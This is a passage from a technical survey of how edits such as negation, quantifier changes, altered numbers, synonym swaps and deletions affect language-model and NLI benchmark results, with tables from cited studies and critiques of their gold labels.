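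Yoon and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with further training, and the results show a weakness in their measures. They first trained Gemma 3-12B in the standard way, on examples of acceptable answers to negated factual questions. On new negated questions, the model then changed its answer 96.8% of the time, up from 58.1%, and always to something of the right kind. But on average, about 92% of its answers to a given type of question were identical. A model that replies "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not a given country's capital is wrong only about France, so it can do very well on this test without considering which answer to exclude.

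The researchers' own method requires a larger shift in the scores when the model is more confident in its original answer. It raised the rate of changed answers to 96.6% while keeping the answers varied. On the five benchmarks not used in training, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A typical item gives the premise "Savir must be at the party" and asks whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. They negated the question by asking "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it not correct that…?", and did the same with "valid". The two negated forms have the same literal meaning, so they have the same gold label, which is "no" for this item. They turned off the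 models' step-by-step reasoning where they could.

| Model | Correct with a prefix | Correct with "not" | Answered "yes" with a prefix | Answered "yes" with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 58.3 |
| All 29 models | 52.3 | 33.6 | – | – |

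The prefix was easier for 25 of the 29 models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 17.5% on yes/no questions worded "Is it not correct that…?" is too far below chance for confusion to explain. Hasan and colleagues point out that this wording is ambiguous, because English speakers also use it to invite agreement, as in "Is it not a lovely day?" On that reading, "yes" means that the statement is correct, and the gold label reverses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then have been right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than with the prefix. Its low score probably reflects a different reading of the question, and a tester who wants a clear label should avoid this wording.

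The ambiguity doesn't fully explain these results. Accuracy across all models was also very low for "Does it not follow that…?", at 29.2%. But it was 56.5% for "Is it not probable that…?", about the same as for the prefixes, even though that question can invite agreement just as easily.

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that current models have more trouble with negation by prefix than with other forms. This is compatible with Hasan and colleagues' finding that prefixes were easier, because their study used only "incorrect" and "invalid", which are common words with plain meanings, and compared them with an ambiguous alternative.

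### "Should" and "should not"

Negation can also be used to test whether a model's opinions are stable. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each followed by a proposal. In one, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate run, with "He should not rob the store". These are judgments about someone else's conduct, and Elkins and Chun warn that the results may not carry over to instructions a model has to follow.

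There is no gold label for a dilemma, but the two answers have to fit together. A model that agrees with one proposal should disagree with the other, so its two agreement rates should add up to about 100%. (Someone who considers an action permissible but not required could reject both proposals. Human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses.)

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Total |
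|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, with or without a "not" in them. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action, so they report that these models endorsed the action 77% of the time after a simple negation. The figure reached 100% for the proposal that he should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store, but that wording changes more than the negation.

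Both figures overstate how often the models supported the action. In the sample that people checked, 39 of the 102 responses counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those 39 the model's explanation opposed it. One possible reason is that the prompt never defined what the model was agreeing with, so some models may have used "disagree" to reject the robbery. The models also had to choose before giving their reasons. When people coded the responses, support for the action across all models was 34% after "should" and 26% after "should not", so negation didn't make the models more favorable to it.

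The commercial models differed widely in how much their answers changed with the wording. The rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to endorse the actions varied by 71 percentage points across all the wordings, compared with 18 for GPT-5.1. Reasoning seems to reduce this variation, since the range for Grok 4.1 was 47 points without it and 20 points with it.

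## Changed quantifiers and numbers

Adding "not" usually reverses a claim. Changing a quantifier, such as "all", "some" or "at least two", can also make the claim weaker or stronger, so the new label depends on how much the premise guarantees. The table gives the labels for seven hypotheses about a party under two premises.

| Hypothesis | Premise: "All guests danced" | Premise: "Some guests danced" |
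|---|---|---|
| **All** guests danced | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Most** guests danced | Entailment | Neutral |
| **At least two** guests danced | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Exactly two** guests danced | Neutral | Neutral |
| **Some** guests danced | Entailment | Entailment |
| **Not all** guests danced | Contradiction | Neutral |
| **No** guests danced | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Changing "some" to "most" in the hypothesis preserves the entailment label if the premise is about all the guests, but changes it to neutral if the premise is about some of them.

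### Assumptions behind the labels

Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. If A is the set of guests and B is the set of people who danced, their definitions are:

- some: A ∩ B ≠ ∅ (at least one guest danced)
- all: A ⊆ B (every guest danced)
- most: |A ∩ B| > |A \ B| (more guests danced than didn't)
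- a plain number k: |A ∩ B| = k (exactly k guests danced)

By this definition, "Some guests danced" is true even if they all did. In conversation, people often understand "some" as "some but not all". That reading changes three labels in the table, because "All guests danced" and "Some guests danced" then contradict each other, whichever is the premise, and "Some guests danced" entails "Not all guests danced".

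Test designers must also choose what a plain number means. If "two" means exactly two, then "Three guests danced" contradicts "Two guests danced". If it means at least two, the first sentence entails the second. The table avoids this problem by spelling out "at least" and "exactly".

The labels also require that there were at least two guests. Modern logic counts "All guests danced" as true of a party without guests, since no guest failed to dance. "Some guests danced" is then false, so "all" no longer entails "some". "No guests danced" is true as well, so "all" and "no" don't contradict each other. Aristotle's logic assumes that the things a sentence is about exist. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition on logical arguments followed Aristotle, while standard theorem-proving software follows modern logic, so the team had to add the missing "some" statements.

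### More general and more specific terms

A quantifier also determines which other words in the sentence a tester can change without making it false. In positions that logicians call upward monotone, a true sentence stays true if a more general term replaces the original. In downward monotone positions, it stays true if the replacement is more specific.

| True sentence | Change to the noun | Change to the verb |
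|---|---|---|
| Some dogs are running | Some **animals** are running (more general) | Some dogs are **moving** (more general) |
| All dogs are running | All **puppies** are running (more specific) | All dogs are **moving** (more general) |
| No dogs are running | No **puppies** are running (more specific) | No dogs are **sprinting** (more specific) |

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) formally defines monotonicity for the verb position. A quantifier Q is upward monotone there if Q(A, B′) is true whenever Q(A, B) is true and B ⊆ B′. It is downward monotone if the same holds for B ⊇ B′. Some quantifiers, such as "exactly two", are neither. "Exactly two dogs are running" doesn't entail that exactly two animals are running, because a cat may be running too, and it doesn't entail that exactly two puppies are running.

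Making the same quantifier change in both sentences of a pair can flip its label. "Some dogs are running" entails "Some animals are running", but the pair becomes neutral if "all" or "no" replaces "some" in both sentences. A model that relies only on the fact that dogs are animals would answer "entailment" for all three pairs.

Monotonicity also applies to numbers. If more than 30 million people filed a claim, then more than 15 million did. Lowering the number in a true "more than" statement therefore never makes it false.

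### Number edits in fact-checking claims

Researchers have studied edits to numbers more thoroughly than edits to "some" and "all", at least on recent models. One likely reason is that a program can easily find a number, change it and usually work out whether the claim is still true.

For *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) started with 260 true and 604 false claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated, each paired with evidence. They removed the fact-checkers' summaries so that a model would have to reach its own verdict. A program then altered the numbers in the claims in six ways, and people checked the results.

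| Edit | Original | True claim stays true | True claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits to words) | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | – | 423,823 |
| Negative number | 4% | – | -4% |
| Masking | 100,000 | – | ###### |

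The researchers didn't try to make false claims true, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting the number might not be enough.

The main results cover eight models, three of which were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The simplest prompt contained only instructions, the claim and the evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models on the claims that were originally true. Of these four, only GPT-5 used reasoning.

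| Edit | Correct answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 76 | 83 | 87 | 85 |
| Numeration | True | 77 | 80 | 86 | 93 |
| Approximation | True | 75 | 61 | 72 | 81 |
| Range | True | 73 | 44 | 70 | 80 |
| Numeration | False | 86 | 84 | 69 | 57 |
| Approximation | False | 94 | 95 | 88 | 68 |
| Range | False | 92 | 93 | 82 | 75 |
| Random replacement | False | 89 | 97 | 91 | 79 |
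| Negative number | False | 33 | 55 | 63 | 25 |
| Masking | False | 20 | 26 | 11 | 11 |

A model that always answered "false" would get every label-flipping edit right, so scores on those edits mean little without scores on the label-preserving ones. GPT-5 did better on most of the altered claims than on the unedited ones partly because it leaned toward "false", rejecting 24% of the unedited true claims. GPT-4o mini leaned toward "true", accepting 93% of the true claims with numbers in words but also 43% of the false ones. Gemini was very good at rejecting wrong ranges but also rejected more than half of the correct ones.

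The two lowest rows are weak evidence about numerical ability. A claim with "######" in place of a number is incomplete, and the prompt didn't include the convention of labelling such claims false. Models often treated the symbols as a blank, filled it from the evidence and answered "true". They also tended to read the minus sign in "-4%" as a typo, which is a reasonable guess in many sentences. Only 51 claims had a negative number.

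Numeration is a better test, though its labels are strict. For the label-flipping version, the program raised the number by 10% before writing it in words. One altered claim said that some states received more than "three hundred and thirty thousand dollars" per COVID-19 case, while the figure in the evidence was $300,000. Gemini with reasoning detected the difference but classed it as a minor discrepancy and accepted the claim, so its error was about how closely the numbers must match.

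Some labels may also be wrong because a quantity that exceeds one number also exceeds every smaller number (monotonicity). Aarnes and Setty criticize a model for not rejecting a claim that young people took up more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities. The evidence gave 1.1 million out of 2.5 million, so the claim is true as printed.

### Label-flipping examples in the prompt

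Aarnes and Setty also added examples to the prompt. Given one ordinary true claim and one ordinary false claim, Llama 3.3-70B accepted more of the unedited true claims (92%, up from 87%), but its accuracy fell from 69% to 46% on false numerations and from 82% to 58% on false ranges. GPT-5's scores on the label-flipping edits fell by less than four points.

Another prompt contained six short examples of altered numbers, one for each type of edit, all with the answer "false". One example paired the claim that Saturn has 789 moons with evidence that it has 274. The researchers tested this prompt on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the results with those from the prompt without examples, for both models with reasoning.

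| Edit | Correct answer | Qwen3, no examples | Qwen3, six examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | False | 78 | 90 | 83 | 87 |
| Approximation | False | 89 | 95 | 89 | 92 |
| Range | False | 88 | 95 | 90 | 91 |
| Random replacement | False | 88 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| Negative number | False | 34 | 74 | 59 | 88 |
| Masking | False | 12 | 45 | 17 | 26 |
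| Numeration | True | 85 | 78 | 72 | 63 |
| Approximation | True | 79 | 62 | 68 | 58 |
| Range | True | 78 | 67 | 62 | 55 |

The examples improved every score on claims that had become false and lowered every score on claims that were still true. For numeration, approximation and range, which have both kinds of claim, the loss was larger than the gain in five of the six comparisons (all but Qwen3 on numeration). So the examples mostly made the models more likely to answer "false", which is unsurprising because no example had the answer "true". The large gains on negative numbers and masking probably have a different cause, since the examples showed the models how to treat a minus sign or a row of symbols.

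Gemini without reasoning improved from 44% to 53% accuracy on correct ranges, and its other scores on true claims hardly changed, so the side effect isn't inevitable. Where it did occur, a test with only label-flipping edits would have missed it. An obvious next experiment would be to mix true and false examples.

### Training on edited claims

Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Pro in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. Without examples, the model scored 86% on numeration and 17% on masking, and it was within six points of GPT-5 on every label-flipping edit.

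They also trained small Qwen3 models on the task. After training on unedited claims only, the 8-billion-parameter model got 96% of the unedited true claims right but no more than 13% of the claims in any label-flipping category. It had learned to confirm claims that resembled the evidence. Training on unedited claims and all six edits together raised its accuracy on the label-flipping edits to between 96% and 100%. It also got 89% to 93% of the label-preserving edits right, so it wasn't always answering "false".

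However, the model learned a narrower skill than these scores suggest. The researchers tested it on VitaminC, a dataset that gives two versions of a Wikipedia sentence for each claim, from before and after a revision. In the 5,227 pairs of versions that differed only in a number, the trained model answered both versions correctly 54% of the time, compared with 84% before training. For instance, it accepted that "$24.9 million" supports the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. That works for most of their edits, but a "more than" claim requires the model to check which number is larger.

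The edits probably encouraged this. In one of the paper's examples, an edit meant to flip the label by substituting a range changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed", which is still true if over 30 million people filed. A model trained on such labels learns to ignore the word "over". Also training on VitaminC solved the problem on that dataset, where the model got both versions right in 97% of pairs, and it did no worse on the fact-checking claims.

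### Tests of "some", "all" and "most"

Test sets have included quantifiers for decades, according to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025). But most compare different sentences instead of changing the quantifier in one sentence. Exceptions include the expert edits to NLVR2, such as changing "at least one" to "exactly one", and the 2021 Polyjuice experiments, in which a model gave different answers for "two women" and "ten women".

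In 2022, Cui and colleagues found quantifiers in about 10% of the hypotheses in most NLI datasets and 13% of those in SNLI's test set. Of the 1,300 quantifiers in SNLI's test hypotheses, 988 were plain numbers, 191 were of the "some" type, 65 were of the "all" type and only one was "most". SNLI's standard test score therefore barely measures how well a model handles "most".

Across six test sets, hypotheses with quantifiers lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.3% for BERT and from 87.3% to 85.5% for RoBERTa. To make a harder test, Cui and colleagues wrote 100 pairs with one to three quantifiers in each sentence and produced 200 more by swapping other words. The best model they tried got 48% right, compared with 33% for guessing. They had kept only pairs that RoBERTa got wrong or was unsure about, so this score overstates how often such models failed on quantifiers in general.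 The models were also unstable. One model answered correctly on a pair about how many children wore red or green tops, but failed when the colors were changed to beige and cyan, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

More recent work suggests that swaps involving "all" are easy in short, explicit texts. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 scenarios and changed the quantifier in the hypothesis. In one scenario, a card has five hearts; three are red and two are not.

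| Hypothesis | Intended answer | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| All the hearts were red | False | 96% to 100% |
| Not all the hearts were red | True | 99% to 100% |
| The hearts were red | Neither | 2% to 84% |
| The hearts weren't red | Neither | 0% to 21% |

The models had trouble only when there was no explicit quantifier. Linguists hold that when only some of the hearts are red, "The hearts were red" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for its negation. The models judged the negated sentence false 84% of the time. That may reflect a different use of the word "false" more than a misunderstanding of the sentence. Nakshbandi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 23 of 25 adults, given only two possible answers, rejected both sentences. They didn't collect human answers to their own items.

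Vaguer quantifiers may be harder for models. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that process images and reports that "many" was the hardest quantifier in every language tested. A gold label for "many" is also hard to set, because the word has no fixed threshold. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses questions about "all" and "some" only to check that models understand these words before its main experiments.

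Newer models disagree about whether "all" implies "some". In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 forms of argument, each with two premises and a conclusion. Aristotle's logic accepts all 24, while modern logic accepts only 15. The other nine draw a conclusion about "some" things from premises that contain only "all" or "no", so they are valid only if those things exist. Half of the arguments had a subject that doesn't exist, such as unicorns. The researchers also prompted the models to consider whether the terms were empty.

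The researchers scored each model by both standards. From the two scores, one can calculate how often it accepted the nine disputed forms in English:

| Model | Subject exists | Subject doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 always followed modern logic, while GPT-4o mostly followed Aristotelian logic. Oddly, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always accepted the conclusion when the subject didn't exist, which is when the inference is least justified. Zang and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble producing a counterexample when there are no real instances.

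GPT-5 applied modern logic perfectly, yet it would get all nine disputed forms wrong by Aristotle's standard. A test that changes "all" to "some" therefore has to state whether the things it describes exist, or it may mark a model wrong for following a different convention.

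## Single-word substitutions in inference tests

Replacing an ordinary noun, verb or adjective (a lexical edit in Polyjuice's list) changes what a sentence claims, whereas changing a quantifier changes how much it claims. After a lexical edit, the label depends mainly on how the new word relates to the old one. Each hypothesis in the table repeats the premise, "A happy man is playing a guitar", with one replacement.

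| Relation of new word to old | Hypothesis | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A **joyful** man is playing a guitar | Entailment |
| More general term | A happy man is playing an **instrument** | Entailment |
| More specific term | A happy **grandfather** is playing a guitar | Neutral |
| Antonym | A **sad** man is playing a guitar | Contradiction |
| Another member of the category | A happy man is playing a **piano** | Contradiction |

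The label is most reliable when the substitute is a more general term, at least in plain positive sentences. After "no" or "all", the more specific term can be the one that preserves the truth. The label for a more specific term is also fairly reliable, unless the premise supplies the missing detail, for instance by mentioning the man's grandson.

Replacing a word with its antonym normally changes an entailment label, but not always to contradiction. In one swap that Chen and colleagues used, the premise is about employers who are still driving, and the hypothesis replaces "employers" with "employees". The premise leaves open whether employees drive, so the new label should be neutral.

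Swaps within a category have the least certain labels. A man can hold a saxophone and an electric guitar at once, so a contradiction label assumes that the premise mentions everything important in the scene. Terms within a category can also overlap. "Doctor" and "mother" both describe people, but one woman can be both, so replacing one with the other gives a neutral pair.

### A test set of one-word changes

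Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test set from premises in SNLI's training data. A program made each hypothesis by replacing one word, or occasionally a short phrase, in a premise. The replacements came from word lists on websites for English learners, along with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words.

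Every new word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so a model couldn't fail just because a word was unfamiliar. A filter also dropped sentences in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that was rare in Wikipedia, such as "Michael Syria" when "Syria" replaced "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan".

Three crowd workers then checked each pair by answering three questions:

1. Do the sentences describe the same event? If not, the label was contradiction.
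2. If they do, does the hypothesis add information? The label was neutral if it did and entailment if it didn't.
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical? A single "yes" removed the pair.

The majority answer decided the label. The final set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and only 47 are neutral. People find it easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%, but models from 2018 did much worse on it than on SNLI.

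| System | SNLI test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8 |

The first three models had learned about words only from text. Adding MNLI to their training data raised their scores on the new test by 6 to 14 points, but the scores stayed well below those on SNLI.

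KIM is a version of ESIM that also receives the WordNet relation between each word in the premise and its counterpart in the hypothesis. This information added less than a point on SNLI's own test but 18 points on the new one, so the standard test had hardly measured knowledge of word relations. The last row shows a rule that looks up the two differing words and ignores the rest of the sentence. For example, it outputs "contradiction" if the words are antonyms or belong to the same narrow category.

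### Accuracy by word category

The averages conceal enormous differences between kinds of word:

| Category | Example | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |
| Colors | red, blue | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 41.6 | 70.4 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
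| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

The near-perfect scores on synonyms are misleading. Decomposable Attention labeled 97.5% of the synonym examples correctly but only 2.1% of the ordinal examples, roughly as expected of a model that predicts "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. Glockner and colleagues also attribute the synonym scores to word overlap.

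They found two reasons for the failures on contradictions. The first was that these models represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", get similar representations. Decomposable Attention's accuracy was 46.2% for contradicting words with moderately similar representations and 20.2% for those with the most similar ones. The second reason was a lack of examples, since ESIM needed separate examples for each pair of words. It got 40.2% of pairs right if it had never seen the two words in a contradiction during training, 70.6% if it had seen them one to four times, and 98.5% if it had seen them a hundred or more times.

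Glockner and colleagues conclude from KIM's results that the test requires only knowledge of word relations. The results on planets don't fully support this. The WordNet rule got all 60 planet pairs right, while KIM, with access to the same database, got 5% right. KIM still had to learn from SNLI how to use the relations, and SNLI rarely mentions planets.

### Later models on the set

By the end of 2019, models had nearly solved the test. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, measured scores of 92.2% to 94.8% for BERT and MT-DNN, a related model. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, got 95.8% with a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI, slightly above the human estimate.

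The improvement didn't extend to every kind of edit. Chien and Kalita also tested pairs such as "The managers were advised by the athlete" and "The managers advised the athlete", which use nearly the same words but reverse the roles. The smaller BERT model correctly rejected the inference in 3.6% of cases and the larger one in 29.8%. The BERT model that scored 95.8% on single-word swaps scored only 62.8% when Richardson and colleagues combined more general and more specific words with quantifiers.

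No score for a current frontier model on the 2018 set appears to be public. Even *Lost in Inference* (2024), which revisits inference benchmarks for large language models, uses SNLI, MNLI and several harder sets but not this one. The closest result comes from *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025), which tested Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on word-relation pairs drawn partly from the 2018 set, with only two possible labels. Asked directly, Zephyr answered "not entailed" almost every time, so it got 94.6% of the non-entailments right but only 6.7% of the entailments.

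### Why a test needs synonyms and antonyms

Decomposable Attention mostly ignored the new word, and Zephyr rejected nearly everything. Either behavior can score very well on a test that contains mainly one type of swap. The table shows how two extreme strategies would score on three of the swaps from the beginning of this section.

| Swap | Gold label | Ignores the new word: "entailment" | Reacts to any new word: "contradiction" |
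|---|---|---|---|
| happy → joyful | Entailment | Right | Wrong |
| happy → sad | Contradiction | Wrong | Right |
| man → grandfather | Neutral | Wrong | Wrong |

The first strategy would get full marks on a test with only synonyms, as would the second on a test with only antonyms. Both fail when the substitute is a more specific term, which makes the pair neutral, but the 2018 set has almost no neutral pairs. Because 87% of its pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the 2018 table, including KIM and the WordNet rule. Glockner and colleagues recognized this bias and recommended using the set only alongside SNLI's own test.

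BERT's result holds despite this objection. At 95.8% accuracy, it made about 344 mistakes. Even if all of them were on entailments, it got at least 638 of the 982 entailments right, while the blanket strategy would have got none right.

Training can also push a model toward one of the extremes. Synonym training made BERT miss more antonyms, and it affected RoBERTa more. Chen and colleagues report that the success rate of synonym attacks on RoBERTa fell from 31% to 10%, while that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%.

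### Synonyms in benchmark questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) applied synonym swaps to three benchmarks that developers still use to compare models. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others ranging from Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) to Qwen3 (235 billion). The benchmarks were MMLU (15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), a sample of 1,000 questions from SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (135 open questions about medical cases).

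Llama 3.3-70B replaced words throughout each item with synonyms, so these edits are much larger than Glockner and colleagues' single-word swaps. It also produced a second version that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Every model answered the original and both rewritten versions.

| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, structure | Rank agreement (τ), synonyms | Rank agreement (τ), structure |
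|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1, %) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms lowered scores more than changes of structure on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, GPT-5-Nano had the largest loss, from 69.6% to 59.4%.

The last two columns compare the ranking of the models before and after the edits, using Kendall's τ:

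τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The changes in ranking are modest, although Kostić and colleagues describe leaderboards as brittle. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that about 14 pairs changed order, and 0.98 means two or three. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym swaps. The four models that overtook it were within half a point of it both before and after, on the SQuAD score that gives credit for answers with similar meanings. The swaps therefore mostly reordered nearly tied models, and the ranking is a weak reason to choose between such models anyway.

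The researchers also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the drop. This is partly because weak models start near the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so their scores have little room to fall. Llama 3.2-1B, for example, started at 25.7%. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from a score of 86.1%, while Llama 3.2-3B lost 7.0 from 58.0%, but the smaller model lost a larger share of its score above guessing (21% compared with 16%). On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

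### Near-synonyms and doubtful labels

All of this depends on the rewritten questions still having the same correct answers. Kostić and colleagues told Llama to preserve meaning and technical terms, but they don't report having people check the results, and their example raises doubts. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, Llama changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and changed "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit".

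Someone who knows Maslow's work could still choose the right option here, but the question now tests whether they recognize a disguised term. Other swaps could remove the correct answer. "Speed" and "velocity" are synonyms in everyday English, but in physics only velocity has a direction. If a question asks which quantity is a vector, replacing "velocity" with "speed" in the options may leave no correct option.

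The 7.72-point drop therefore reflects both sensitivity to wording and an unknown amount of damage that rewriting did to the questions. The smaller drop on SQuAD is consistent with this, since rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. However, the tasks also differ in other ways. Having people answer a sample of the original and rewritten MMLU questions would help separate the two effects.

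Memorization is another possible cause. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models, and suggested that the models had partly memorized the original wording. If so, paraphrasing should lower accuracy more on older benchmarks, because models have had more opportunity to see them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found only a weak tendency of this kind across six benchmarks, which could be due to chance.

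Older synonym tests preserved meaning less well. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that one WordNet-based method had replaced in news articles to make a classifier fail. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the article, while 75.4% were synonyms of it in a different sense. For instance, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which works for a travel agent's advice but not for "I highly recommend it" in a film review.

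A bad synonym can leave the label correct. The classifier had to identify the topic of an article, and a football report with several odd words is still about sports. In natural language inference, where one word can decide the label, the same swaps would make more labels wrong. Using a language model to generate replacements doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's 30 best suggestions, the list contained on average 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms.

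### Replacing a word in both sentences

A tester who makes the same replacement in the premise and the hypothesis doesn't need synonyms. "A boy is swimming in a lake" entails "A boy is swimming", and the label stays the same if "girl" replaces "boy" in both. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) used this method to generate at least 20 edited versions of each of several thousand SNLI and MNLI pairs.

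Replacing a word with the same substitute in both sentences can still flip a label. The premise "two poodles and a boy swim" entails "only one boy swims", but if "poodle" replaces "boy" in both, there are three poodles and the hypothesis is false. The researchers therefore excluded substitutes that were already in the sentence. That rule still allows "dog", which also makes the hypothesis false because poodles are dogs. Such cases seem to be rare, since a manual check of 100 edited pairs from each of three test sets found no changed labels.

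The tests covered inference classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, along with Gemma 2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B. The models were about as accurate on individual edited pairs as on the originals, but accuracy fell considerably when a model had to get a large share of an original's edited versions right. Some of that fall is unavoidable, as it is for consistency on large contrast sets, because a model with 90% accuracy would get all 20 versions right only 12% of the time if its mistakes were random. The models had more trouble with replaced verbs than with replaced nouns or adjectives.

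## Deleted words and missing information

Deleting a detail from a plain statement leaves a weaker claim. "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" becomes "A man is playing a guitar", which is true whenever the longer sentence is. In natural language inference, the effect on the label depends on whether the tester shortens the premise or the hypothesis.

| Original label | After a deletion from the hypothesis | After a deletion from the premise |
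|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Entailment or neutral |
| Neutral | Neutral or entailment | Neutral |
| Contradiction | Any of the three | Contradiction or neutral |

Deleting words from the hypothesis preserves entailment because the shorter sentence claims less. Deleting words from the premise keeps a neutral pair neutral, because if the full premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, a premise with less information can't either. Contradictions are the least stable because either deletion can change the label. If the guitarist is on a stage in the premise and in a kitchen in the hypothesis, deleting "in a kitchen" from the hypothesis gives entailment, and deleting "on a stage" from the premise gives neutral.

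All this assumes that the shorter sentence follows from the longer one, which isn't always true. Deleting words after "no" makes the claim stronger, an effect of monotonicity. "No dogs are running" rules out more than "No dogs are running in the park". Some modifiers also cancel the word they modify, since a toy gun isn't a gun and someone who almost won didn't win.

Deleting words from a question or a math problem can remove information that the answer depends on. The gold label then changes from a definite answer to "not enough information".

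### Random deletions

Deleting words at random often produces text that no longer makes sense. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, deleted up to four words per example in five datasets, including film reviews and questions about facts. Three annotators checked the results until they had 200 usable versions from each dataset. A version was usable if it still made sense for the task and the annotators could keep or correct its label. For example, "How much a ticket for the Titanic?" is still recognizably a question about a price.

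| Words deleted | Versions checked per dataset | Usable share, all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 to 261 | 85% |
| Up to 2 | 248 to 327 | 70% |
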